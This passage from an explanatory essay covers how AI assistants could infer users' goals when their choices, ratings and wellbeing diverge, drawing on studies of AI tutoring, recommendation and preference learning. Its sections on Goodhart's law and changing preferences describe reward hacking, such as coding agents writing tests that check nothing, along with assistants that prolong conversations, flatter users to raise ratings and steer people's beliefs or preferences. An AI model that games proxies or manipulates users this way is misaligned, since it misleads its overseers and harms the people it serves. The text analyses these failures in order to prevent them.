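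Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed, using sadness at the end of conversations as the measure of wanting:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45% | 23% |
| Wanting did not rise | 14% | 18% |

Some people would have been among the 23% who wanted the AI more but liked it less even if their ratings had only fluctuated at random. Comparing warm and cold versions of the AI gives better evidence, since random fluctuations should affect both equally. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more ended up in this group. The figure was one in 11 when warm versions used for personal conversations were compared with cold versions used for political ones.

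It is less clear that the trial measured wanting in Berridge's sense. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, and someone can be sad to say goodbye without feeling driven to return. Participants also followed a fixed schedule, so the trial could not show whether people would choose to talk more as they enjoyed it less. At the end, 44% spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI, but this share did not differ significantly between the warm and cold versions. The results do show that a rating from someone's first conversation poorly predicts how much they will like the AI a month later.

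Ratings may not reflect wellbeing either. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, analyses 36,027 messages between 52 people and the companion chatbot Replika from a 21-day randomised study. How much people liked the chatbot did not correlate with their wellbeing. People who liked it more tended to describe the relationship as closer, but also to express more distress and speak more negatively about themselves. With only 52 people, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.27 to 0.27, so the thesis rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

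In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger group, with less information about each person. They used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that the assistant might distort people's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Some users, for example, repeatedly asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

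Users gave a higher share of positive ratings than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. They may have rated the conversations before they saw the consequences. Some users who had sent messages written by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". According to Anthropic's summary of the research, ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had actually acted against their values or handed over their judgement. Ratings stayed high when people had adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

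Sharma and colleagues also suggest that some people may really want to defer to an AI. The ratings may also reflect what the conversations were about. The risks were most common in areas such as relationships, and people may rate conversations about relationships more highly whether or not the AI is taking over their decisions. The comparison therefore shows that a positive rating is little evidence that someone hasn't been disempowered, but not that people like being disempowered.

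### Recovering values from inconsistent behaviour

Kleinberg and colleagues ask what a platform could learn if it wanted only to make its users happy but could observe only how long they stayed. In their model, each user has an impulsive system, which keeps them on the platform when something is tempting, and a reflective system, whose judgement counts as what the user really values.

Suppose someone is reading a feed. After each item, they are still interested in the next one with probability q. While they are interested, each item is worth v to them. Once they lose interest, further items are worth nothing, and the reflective system wants to stop. But after each item the impulsive system takes control with probability p and makes them read another. Each item also takes time that would have been worth w elsewhere. The expected number of items is then:

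L = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term is the number of items they read with interest, and the second is the number they read on impulse afterwards. The value of the session to the reflective system is:

U = v/(1 − q) − w·L

With q = 0.9, v = 3 and w = 1, the person reads ten interesting items on average. If the platform makes its feed more tempting by raising p, it gets these results:

| p | Items read | Value to the person |
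|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

Time on the platform rises while its value to the person falls. Until the last row, each change would make the platform's data look better. But if the reflective system decides whether to open the feed and foresees what will happen, the person quits entirely when the value drops below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to explain why people sometimes go "cold turkey" after a period of heavy use.

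A longer session can also be better for the person. If p stays at 0.5 and the platform finds 18 interesting items instead of 10, the person again reads 19 items, but the session is worth 35 to them rather than 11. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases by session length. It could learn more from decisions people make away from the feed, such as whether they come back after a holiday or set themselves a time limit.

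This depends on the reflective system making those decisions. Someone who opens the feed out of habit, before thinking about it, will keep coming back even if the sessions are worth less than nothing to them. If wanting can grow while liking falls, returning is weaker evidence of value than the model assumes.

The method in *MTRec* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It is meant for recommendation systems that learn from clicks, which can mislead because people click on attractive headlines and then dislike the articles. The paper calls a person's private satisfaction after each action their "mental reward". It assumes that people act to get as much of this as possible over time, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer it:

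r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[log Σ_b exp Q(s′, b)]

MTRec uses clicks to estimate Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. To get the reward from the action itself, it subtracts the value of what comes next, weighted by γ, which sets how much the future counts. Many rewards fit the same clicks, as Cao and colleagues proved, so MTRec adds a penalty that favours small rewards. It also estimates a range of possible rewards for each action, since the same video may please someone one day but not another.

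The idea is that people show their disappointment in what they do later. Suppose someone sees two similar headlines in a row and clicks the first 80% of the time. If they skip it, they also click the second 80% of the time, but if they read it and are disappointed, they click the second only 20% of the time. Setting the reward for skipping to 0 and γ to 1, instead of using MTRec's penalty, keeps the calculation simple. For the disappointed reader, the formula gives the second article a reward of −1.4, which is reasonable. But it gives the first article 2.8, twice what it would give if the article had not disappointed them.

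The formula gets the first article wrong because it assumes that the person knew what would happen. It infers that someone who read the article knowing it would put them off the next one must have found it very rewarding. This kind of method can learn that a person now dislikes something, but it will treat the mistake that taught them to dislike it as a rewarding choice. It would also treat an hour of impulsive scrolling as an hour of satisfaction.

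In a test of MTRec on a commercial short-video platform, average viewing time rose by 7% over a week. This shows that the inferred rewards helped predict what people would watch, but not that people were more satisfied, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model viewing time can rise whether or not satisfaction does. Measuring satisfaction would require asking viewers, or checking how many still used the platform some months later.

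### Four answers to what should count

Each formal method needs someone to decide in advance whose judgement counts. The learner from the earlier example picks the full solution on four evenings out of five, and rates those evenings 6 out of 10 for enjoyment, compared with 4 for evenings with hints. Every Sunday, they say they wish they had used hints all week. They can solve 70% of new exercises alone after a week of hints, compared with 40% after a week of solutions.

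An assistant that follows choices would give this learner solutions. People usually know far more about their own circumstances than an assistant does, and they have to live with their choices, whereas they can state good intentions without acting on them. Following choices also keeps the assistant from overriding people's judgment with its own. But choices depend on what is on offer and how easy it is to get. If the solution is one click away and the hint takes three, the assistant has partly produced the preference it then claims to respect.

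Real choices can also come from unusual people or rest on poor judgement. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) give the example of using the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much people value a longer life. People who take such jobs may mind danger less than others do, and most people are bad at judging small risks of death. Abdel Haq and colleagues conclude that choices are not automatically a better guide than what people say.

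An assistant that followed experience would also give the learner solutions, since the learner enjoys those evenings more. This view works best where choices are the least reliable guide, as with the man and his toasters. It counts every hour a person lives through, including hours they forget or leave out of their plans. When a learner resolves each Sunday to struggle through the week, they commit themselves to work they will have to do while tired. The main objection is the experience machine. Many people want to be able to program as well as to have pleasant evenings, and an assistant that counted only their feelings would treat that wish as an error.

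If reflective endorsement should count, an assistant should help people get what they would approve of when calm and well informed. It would give hints, rather than answers, to someone who wants to learn. By this standard, a man who picks a toaster that shocks him is making a mistake, because he would switch if somebody told him about the shock. A student who picks a demanding career may not be making a mistake, because they may already know that it will make them less happy and want it anyway.

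It is hard to say which reflection counts. The learner is calm on Sunday partly because they are not tired, so they may expect too much of themselves on Thursday, when they have to do the work. They may also say what sounds admirable, or repeat something the assistant suggested. Benjamin and colleagues asked some participants, "which would you want yourself to choose?" This helps a little because it separates what people expect to do from what they approve of, but people can still give a flattering answer.

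The remaining view is that some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whatever they choose, feel or say. The strongest case for it is a person who has adopted a false belief after talking to an AI. They may have chosen the conversations, enjoyed them and rated them highly, and they would endorse them if asked. Only a standard that includes whether their beliefs are true shows that something has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues use such a standard when they count false beliefs as disempowering, but they rely on the person's own values for everything else.

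Someone has to write an objective standard, and people disagree about what should be on the list and how much each item matters. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked Americans to choose between paired life stories. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs, but the correlation between two people's choices about the same pair was only 0.22. An assistant that gave everyone what most people prefer would often be wrong about what an individual prefers.

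Endorsement seems the best default for an assistant, mainly because the person can correct it. If they only want the exercises finished, they can say so, whereas they may never find out that an assistant has been maximising their enjoyment or following someone else's list. The other views are still useful as checks on the endorsement. The assistant could show this learner that they solved 70% of new exercises after using hints and 40% after using solutions, but enjoyed the evenings with hints less. If they still prefer hints on a Thursday evening as well as on a Sunday, their answer deserves more weight than their requests or their enjoyment.

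### Working out the cause of a disagreement

The views conflict less often once the assistant knows why a person's choices and reports differ. For example, a learner who overestimates how much solutions help may stop asking for them after learning the facts. Each observation in the table makes one cause more likely than another, though several causes can apply to the same person at once.

| Disagreement | Likely causes | What would tell them apart |
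|---|---|---|
| Says they want to learn, but asks for solutions | Habit; misprediction of what solutions teach; a wish to look good | Offer a hint first for a week. Someone acting from habit will often take it. Then show them how they do on new exercises alone. Someone who overrated solutions should ask for fewer, while someone who only wanted to look good has no reason to. |
| Keeps coming back, but enjoys it less | Habit, or wanting without liking; a goal other than pleasure | Ask what they hope to get from the next session, and see whether they stop once they have it. Someone with another goal should stop, while someone with a habit will tend to carry on. |
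| Rates the help highly, but does worse afterwards | Misprediction; politeness; a goal other than the one measured | Show them the later result and ask for a new rating. Someone who mispredicted should lower it. Someone with another goal should keep it the same, and a polite person will also give high ratings to help that was plainly bad. |
| Chooses what they expect to enjoy less | A goal other than pleasure; habit; a wish to look good | Ask which option they would want themselves to choose, and let them choose again in private. Someone with another goal should stand by the choice both times. Someone acting from habit may wish they chose differently, and someone who wanted to look good may switch in private. |
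| Says they would enjoy something, but never chooses it | Misprediction; habit; a wish to look good | Make it easy to try once, and ask how it feels while they are doing it. Someone who had just never got round to it should enjoy it. Someone who mispredicted will be disappointed, and someone who wanted to look good may avoid trying it at all. |

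## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

It can take weeks to work out why a person's choices differ from their reports, but someone stuck on an exercise wants help now, so the assistant has to act while several goals are still possible.

Researchers model this problem as an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. To earn the reward, the assistant has to learn about the goal from what the person says and does. In the full game, each player chooses a strategy with the other's in mind, so the person might act partly to teach the assistant. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues point out that such strategies are usually too hard to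 compute and may require too much of people. If the assistant instead uses a fixed model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant of this kind, called CLIPS. In one example, a person trying to reach a gem behind locked doors asks for "the red key" when there are several red keys. CLIPS considers each possible goal, the joint plan the person would make for it, and how likely they would be to describe that plan in those words. It then takes the action with the least expected effort. In this case, it fetches the red key that fits the person's likely plan.

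CLIPS also leaves its own actions out of the evidence about the goal. Otherwise, if it had done nothing, it might infer that the person's goal needed no help. Similarly, an assistant that has just given someone a solution should not treat its own action as a sign that they wanted it. But CLIPS chooses actions as if all its uncertainty would disappear after the next step, so, like Aura, it has no reason to ask a question.

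It often matters who does the work when a goal depends on a person's inner state, unlike when the goal involves only keys and doors. If an assistant solves a puzzle for someone who wanted to solve it themselves, it permanently prevents them from achieving that goal. Assistance games also assume that the person knows the reward, but learners often can't tell which help has taught them something.

The order of help therefore matters, because a person can still get the solution after a hint, but a hint is useless once they have seen the solution.

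### The solution, or a hint first?

Suppose the two kinds of help have these values in the exercise example:

| Help | Wants the exercise finished (F) | Wants to learn (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 10 | 0 |
| Hint first | 8.5 | 8 |

A person with goal F who gets a hint first can ask again and receive the solution, so they lose only 1.5 for the delay. The expected values are:

Solution = 10 × (1 − P(L))

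Hint first = 8.5 × (1 − P(L)) + 8 × P(L)

After the person asked for the full solution, the assistant that ignored tiredness put P(L) at 0.11. That makes the solution worth 8.9 and the hint 8.4, so it should give the solution. The assistant that allowed for tiredness put P(L) at 0.27, which makes the solution worth 7.3 and the hint 8.4. It should start with a hint, even though F is still much more likely, because spoiling the exercise for a learner loses 8, while delaying someone in a hurry loses only 1.5. The two options are equally good when P(L) is 1.5/(1.5 + 8), or 0.16.

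Giving the solution first is sometimes safer than starting with a hint. If the exercise were due in ten minutes and the delay carried a penalty of 6, the break-even probability would rise to 0.43, and the assistant should give the solution. A missed deadline is also irreversible, and a frustrated learner may give up and not come back.

The assistant could ask about the goal first. If the answers were always right, the assistant could give each person the better kind of help, which would be worth 9.45 on average, 1.09 more than giving everyone a hint first.

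Real answers are less reliable. In the earlier example, 90% of learners and 40% of people with goal F said "I want to learn this." The assistant should still start with a hint after that answer, so the question can help only when people answer differently. Of every 100 people who ask for the solution, about 73 have goal F, and 44 of them would answer differently and avoid the delay, gaining 66 in total. Just under three learners would also answer differently and lose 8 each, or 22 in total. The question therefore produces an average gain of 0.44 per person, and it is worth asking only if the interruption causes a smaller loss than that.

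With the more neutral wording, 80% of learners and 20% of people with goal F said they wanted to learn, and the question is also worth 0.44. It spares more people with goal F the delay, but it spoils the exercise for twice as many learners. A question has value only if some answer would change what the assistant does. If only half of the tired learners say they want to learn, the original question is worth nothing, because P(L) is 35% after one answer and 21% after the other, and the assistant should start with a hint in both cases.

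### What the help does to learning

The example assumes a full solution is worth nothing to a learner. Trials of AI help suggest this is too pessimistic for some learners but roughly right for others.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, ran a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports that the trial covered about fifty classrooms, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints but not solutions.

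During practice, students did 48% better with GPT Base than with no AI, and 127% better with GPT Tutor. When they later worked without AI, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had practiced without it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of this loss, but its advantage in practice did not carry over. An assistant that judged its help by how well students did while using it would have greatly overestimated how much either version helped them learn.

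In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write all the code. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The unassisted group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to debug.

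The assisted group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. People in the assisted group also felt they had learned less than people in the other group felt they had. They had in fact learned less, so the groups' impressions matched the actual difference in learning, unlike in Deslauriers and colleagues' physics classes.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI:

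| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

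The people in the first and last rows began in nearly the same way, by asking for code, but their scores were 47 points apart. The last row had only two people, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those two may have been more interested. But if the difference is real, a solution can teach someone who goes on to ask about it. If a solution were worth 4 to a learner instead of 0, the break-even probability in the exercise example would be 0.27, and the assistant could reasonably choose either option. It could also make the solution more useful by asking the person to explain a line of it.

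Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether AI help also makes people give up sooner. In the first of three experiments, one group worked on 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and another group worked on them without it. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. The GPT-5 group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

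Some of this difference may have come from who stayed in the analysis. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak solvers could pass that test by using GPT-5. In the second experiment, they used a pretest without AI instead. Among the 585 people who remained, the gap was smaller (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

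Most of the loss came from the 61% of GPT-5 users who said they mainly got answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest. People again chose how to use the AI, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved, so many probably just wanted to finish, and direct answers may have been the right help for them.

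AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were free to use AI averaged about 63% on a short test right afterwards, compared with 56% for the others. They were also more likely to cheat on this test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could explain up to about a third of the difference. A week later, the students who had been free to use AI were still ahead, by about 55% to 50%.

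The benefits again varied with how students used the AI. Those who had it do the writing produced essays that were 0.54 standard deviations better at the time, but that advantage was gone a week later, when they wrote without it. Those who used it mainly to explain things kept about two thirds of their gain on the test.

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement between these trials. People learn fractions and programming largely by practising, and an AI can do the practice for them. The undergraduates were learning facts and concepts, and the AI reduced the time they spent writing, which left them more time to read. Contractor and Reyes also compare estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which average a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses mostly come from settings where the AI could do the learner's practice, and the gains from settings where it acted as a coach.

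### Study modes

In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic introduced learning modes, which guide a person with questions and hints and usually hold back the full answer at first. In the exercise example, this means always choosing the hint first. A person who turns the mode on also tells the assistant that they want to learn, and may do so before they are tired. Leaving it off is weaker evidence of goal F, because many learners will not have thought to turn it on.

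The trials that Contractor and Reyes review offer some support for this design. Students who practised with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance gained 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations on tests, and in another experiment guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. But a teacher can also keep students from looking for the answer elsewhere. At home, a tired learner can turn the mode off or open another chat, so the classroom results may overstate how well study modes work there.

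### Training an assistant to ask

Study modes rely on the person to say what they want. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, present a method called CURIO that trains an assistant to find out. It treats the conversation as a POMDP in which the type of user is hidden. After each reply, the assistant earns a reward for any improvement in its belief:

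reward = usual reward + γ·φ(new belief) − φ(old belief)

Here φ scores the belief, for example by the probability it gives to the user's true type, and γ sets how much the future counts. In theory, adding this reward makes the best strategy easier to learn without changing it.

Wan and colleagues tested the method on simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. A language model compared the trained teacher's conversations with those of an ordinary teacher, which did not have the extra reward. It preferred the trained teacher for personalisation in 75% of comparisons, but the ordinary teacher for overall quality in 60%. A version that scored beliefs by the logarithm of the probability did better than the ordinary teacher on both measures.

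A slight change to the reward led assistants to prolong conversations. Suppose the assistant's belief in the true type rises from 50% to 90% and then stays there. Rewarding the improvement gives it 0.4 once, but rewarding the belief's accuracy above chance, as the changed version did, gives it 0.4 on every turn.

Another version rewarded the teacher for being certain, whether or not its belief about a student's type was right. This led the teacher to push students towards one type. For example, it insisted on hands-on activities even after a student had asked for stories. PUMA's reward for low uncertainty could cause the same problem. Rewarding accuracy avoids it, but this requires knowing the true type, as is the case with simulated students.

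Assistants that have not had such training often ask too few questions. In *PREFDISCO*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models answer problems from ten existing tests for simulated users with hidden preferences about explanations, such as how much technical language to use. The models could ask up to five questions but asked only about 1.5 on average. In 29% of the combinations of model and test, answers that the models tried to personalise matched the user's preferences less well than generic answers did. Models that asked more questions tended to do better.

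Personalising also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of problems right without it, 61.8% when the researchers told them the preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss therefore came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from having to ask about them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test covers only how people like things explained. A model could learn that someone wants plain language and a friendly tone without learning whether they want to be given the solution.

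A planner can also work out which questions it needs to ask. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* that people leave out whatever they think is unavoidable. In their example, a tourist wants to see the city centre but asks only for a route to a museum. They assume any route will pass through the centre because they have never heard of the metro, which would bypass it.

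For each set of beliefs the person might have about the world, the method finds the points that every route to the goal passes through, since these are what the person might want but not mention. If one plan can include all of these points, the assistant follows it without asking. Otherwise, it asks the fewest questions needed to find a plan that covers what the person wants. In simulated mazes with 64 squares, this reduced the average number of questions from 11.6 to 3.2, although in another layout it saved none. In a study with 54 people, 68.5% preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to a robot that asked about everything.

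This describes many learners well. Before AI assistants, hardly anyone could finish a programming exercise without working out how to do it, so people who wanted to learn had no need to say so. They may still ask only for a working program, without noticing that the assistant lets them skip the learning. Under this method, the assistant would treat learning as a possible unstated goal and ask about it only if it could not provide both the program and the learning. But Tulli and colleagues assume that people always answer correctly, and a tired learner may not.

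### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant could also try to increase what the person is able to do, without working out what they want. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants to maximise a person's empowerment, the measure of control that Lidayan and colleagues applied to players of a survival game. This version adds up the control over time:

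Empowerment = expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(a_H; s⁺ given s)

I is again mutual information, now between the person's action a_H and a later state s⁺. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two corridors that lead to different rooms. Their choice determines where they end up, which gives them 1 bit of control. If a blocked door means both corridors lead to the same room, they have 0 bits. An assistant can restore the lost bit by unblocking the door, without knowing which room the person prefers.

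Myers and colleagues prove that under some assumptions more empowerment guarantees the person more reward:

average reward ≥ (e/β) · √Empowerment

Here e is about 2.72, and β is the β from softmax choice. The result holds when the assistant looks far enough ahead and the person can eventually reach every state. It is an average over goals spread evenly across all states, so the guarantee applies to people in general, and a particular person with an unusual goal may get nothing from it.

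They tested the method in the cooking game Overcooked, with a simulated person as the cook. In a cramped kitchen, the cook scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with an assistant that acted at random, and 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward. Since even random actions beat reward inference, the comparison shows mainly that this form of reward inference worked badly there. The empowering assistant also did best in the other two kitchens. In one of them, it learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot.

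This is harder to apply to learning. While the assistant is available, a person who can get any program by asking has as much control over the result as someone who can write the program. Handing over solutions would then seem just as empowering as teaching. To favour teaching, the assistant would have to measure what the person could do without its help, which again requires a test.

Some goals also require giving up options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have a child and can no longer travel as freely. A learner who asks in the morning not to be given solutions that evening is deliberately giving up an option, and an assistant that maximised their options would refuse the request. Empowerment also doesn't account for how a person feels. Someone exhausted after three hours of work may want to make fewer decisions, and would benefit little from having more options.

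Empowering one person can also take power away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines simulated grid worlds in which an assistant helps a user while a bystander is present. The bystander sometimes lost control over their surroundings, both when the assistant inferred the user's goal and when it maximised the user's empowerment, though some kinds of loss occurred only when it maximised empowerment. Similarly, if two students share an exercise and the assistant helps one of them write the whole program, the other could be left with nothing to practise on.

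## Checking whether a proxy has replaced the goal

The designers of an assistant cannot observe an inner state directly, so they have to judge it by a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as a satisfaction rating or a quiz score. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people start to optimise it. For inner-state goals, this can happen in four ways:

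| What goes wrong | Example | What the designers see |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant raises the signal without improving the inner state | It spreads one answer over six messages to increase time spent, which was meant to measure interest, or drills people on the questions in the quiz that was meant to measure understanding | Longer sessions, higher scores |
| The assistant shapes the report | It praises the learner's progress, then asks for a rating just as the code starts to work | Higher ratings |
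| The assistant changes the person so that the goal is easier to meet | It persuades a learner that nobody needs to write loops any more, and they become content with full solutions | A satisfied user |
| The person adopts the measure as their own aim | A learner wants to keep up a 60-day streak and picks easy exercises to protect it | A motivated user |

All four look like success in the data that designers usually collect.

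### The arithmetic of choosing by a proxy

Suppose an assistant drafts 100 explanations and sends the one that it expects to get the highest rating. We can put ratings and learning on scales where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and assume that both follow a bell curve. If r is the correlation between them, then on average:

learning from the chosen explanation = r × its rating

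| Number of drafts | Rating of the best one | Learning if r = 0.6 | Learning if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

A designer who trusted the ratings would expect a gain of 2.5 from 100 drafts, but learners would gain only 1.5, or 0.5 with the weaker proxy. Choosing by rating still helps, and choosing from more drafts helps more. If the correlation stayed the same, a weak proxy would only be inefficient.

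But optimisation tends to lower the correlation, partly because the best-rated explanations have similar ratings and so differ mostly in other ways. When r is 0.6 overall, it is only 0.23 among the top 1% by rating. More seriously, the designers measured the correlation on ordinary explanations. An assistant that searches widely enough will find unusual ones, such as a fluent explanation that skips the hard step, and the correlation may not hold for them.

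*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes two such failures in AI agents that write code. In an extremal failure, raising the proxy past some point makes the outcome worse. For example, an agent that maximises test coverage may write tests that run every line but check nothing. In a causal failure, the proxy and the goal share a cause, and the agent raises the proxy without affecting that cause. Programs with many tests tend to be good because careful people wrote them, but an AI can add tests without taking the same care. Similarly, people stay longer when they are interested, but an assistant can prolong their stay in other ways.

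*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. In the definition, a reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when an AI that optimises the proxy gets less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did. In one simulation, an AI controlled a few of the cars on a motorway. Average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times among normal drivers. When the AI maximised it, its cars blocked the slip roads, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited. The score for journey times became about 25 times worse.

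Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly this can go. With gains measured in standard deviations:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new behaviour differs from the ordinary behaviour, and is 0 if they are the same. For an assistant that picks the best of n drafts, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If r is 0.6 and n is 3, the rating rises by 0.85 and χ² is 0.8, so learning must rise by at least 0.22. With eight or more drafts, the theorem no longer guarantees any gain, and with 100 it allows learning to fall by as much as 5.2. If r is 0.2, it guarantees no gain even with two drafts. These are worst cases, and the bell curve in the table gives much better results, but a designer who knows only the correlation cannot tell which case applies.

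The practical lesson is to penalise an AI for straying from ordinary behaviour. In a test with a language model, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small model's ratings as the proxy and a larger model's as the true score. Optimising the proxy alone lowered the true score from 16.4 to 9.2, while adding their penalty raised it to 16.9. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this work by training an AI to do well under a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. For an assistant, ordinary behaviour might mean what good human tutors do, but staying close to that would also rule out unusual explanations that are better than any tutor's.

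### When the measure becomes the person's aim

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for when people take on a simplified version of their values from outside and let it dominate their decisions. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily targets. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but steps were the only one of the three that came with a number.

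Nguyen also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often compared what different schools were trying to do and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most just tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could.

A person can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone may count steps for a few months, then ask whether they feel better and drop the counter if they don't. A learner can use a streak in the same way. Nguyen accepts that such devices motivate people, and that people often adopt them willingly for that reason. But a ready-made aim has to be easy to measure for everyone, so it won't fit what a particular person wanted. For example, a streak counts days of practice, but the learner may have wanted to write a game for their children.

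Value capture is hard to detect by asking people what they value. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as they always did but use the measure to judge how they are doing. The learner still says "I want to learn to program", but thinks it was a good week because they kept their streak. An assistant would find out more by asking how they decided the week had gone well.

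### Which self to satisfy

The earlier model of the person let an assistant change their inner state but kept the goal fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop this restriction. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, adds a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects how a person judges what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), and the AI's actions affect which θ comes next:

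P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

In their main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100. If he became a conspiracy theorist, he would rate it at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI acts three times. "Satisfy Bob's preferences" then has different answers:

| Whose judgement counts | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
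|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start, for all three steps | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob at the end, looking back | 300 | 0 |

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time roughly follow the middle row. Training on ratings that people give after reading an answer is closer to the last row, where the AI gains most by changing Bob.

Always deferring to what the person wanted at the start fails in other cases. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one and bring him back if he began to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

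Making the AI more short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. It prevents slow manipulation but also hides delayed harm. An AI that looks only one step ahead will always choose clickbait, because it does not count the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most careful objective requires every possible version of the person to judge the AI at least as good as no AI at all. In Bob's case, the AI can meet this requirement only by doing nothing. They also note that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems desirable. Bob could be a child who hates reading but would come to love it, and a good teacher would step in.

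Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so designers should aim to govern that influence. They propose that an AI should improve a person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** it should not set the person's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should still approve at the end of the period.
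- **Bounded influence:** it should not change the person's preferences too much or too fast, compared with a suitable baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment:** it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

The baseline for bounded influence can depend on the setting. For a learner, it might be the influence a human tutor would have. That baseline would allow a good deal of influence that would count against the assistant if the baseline were no AI at all.

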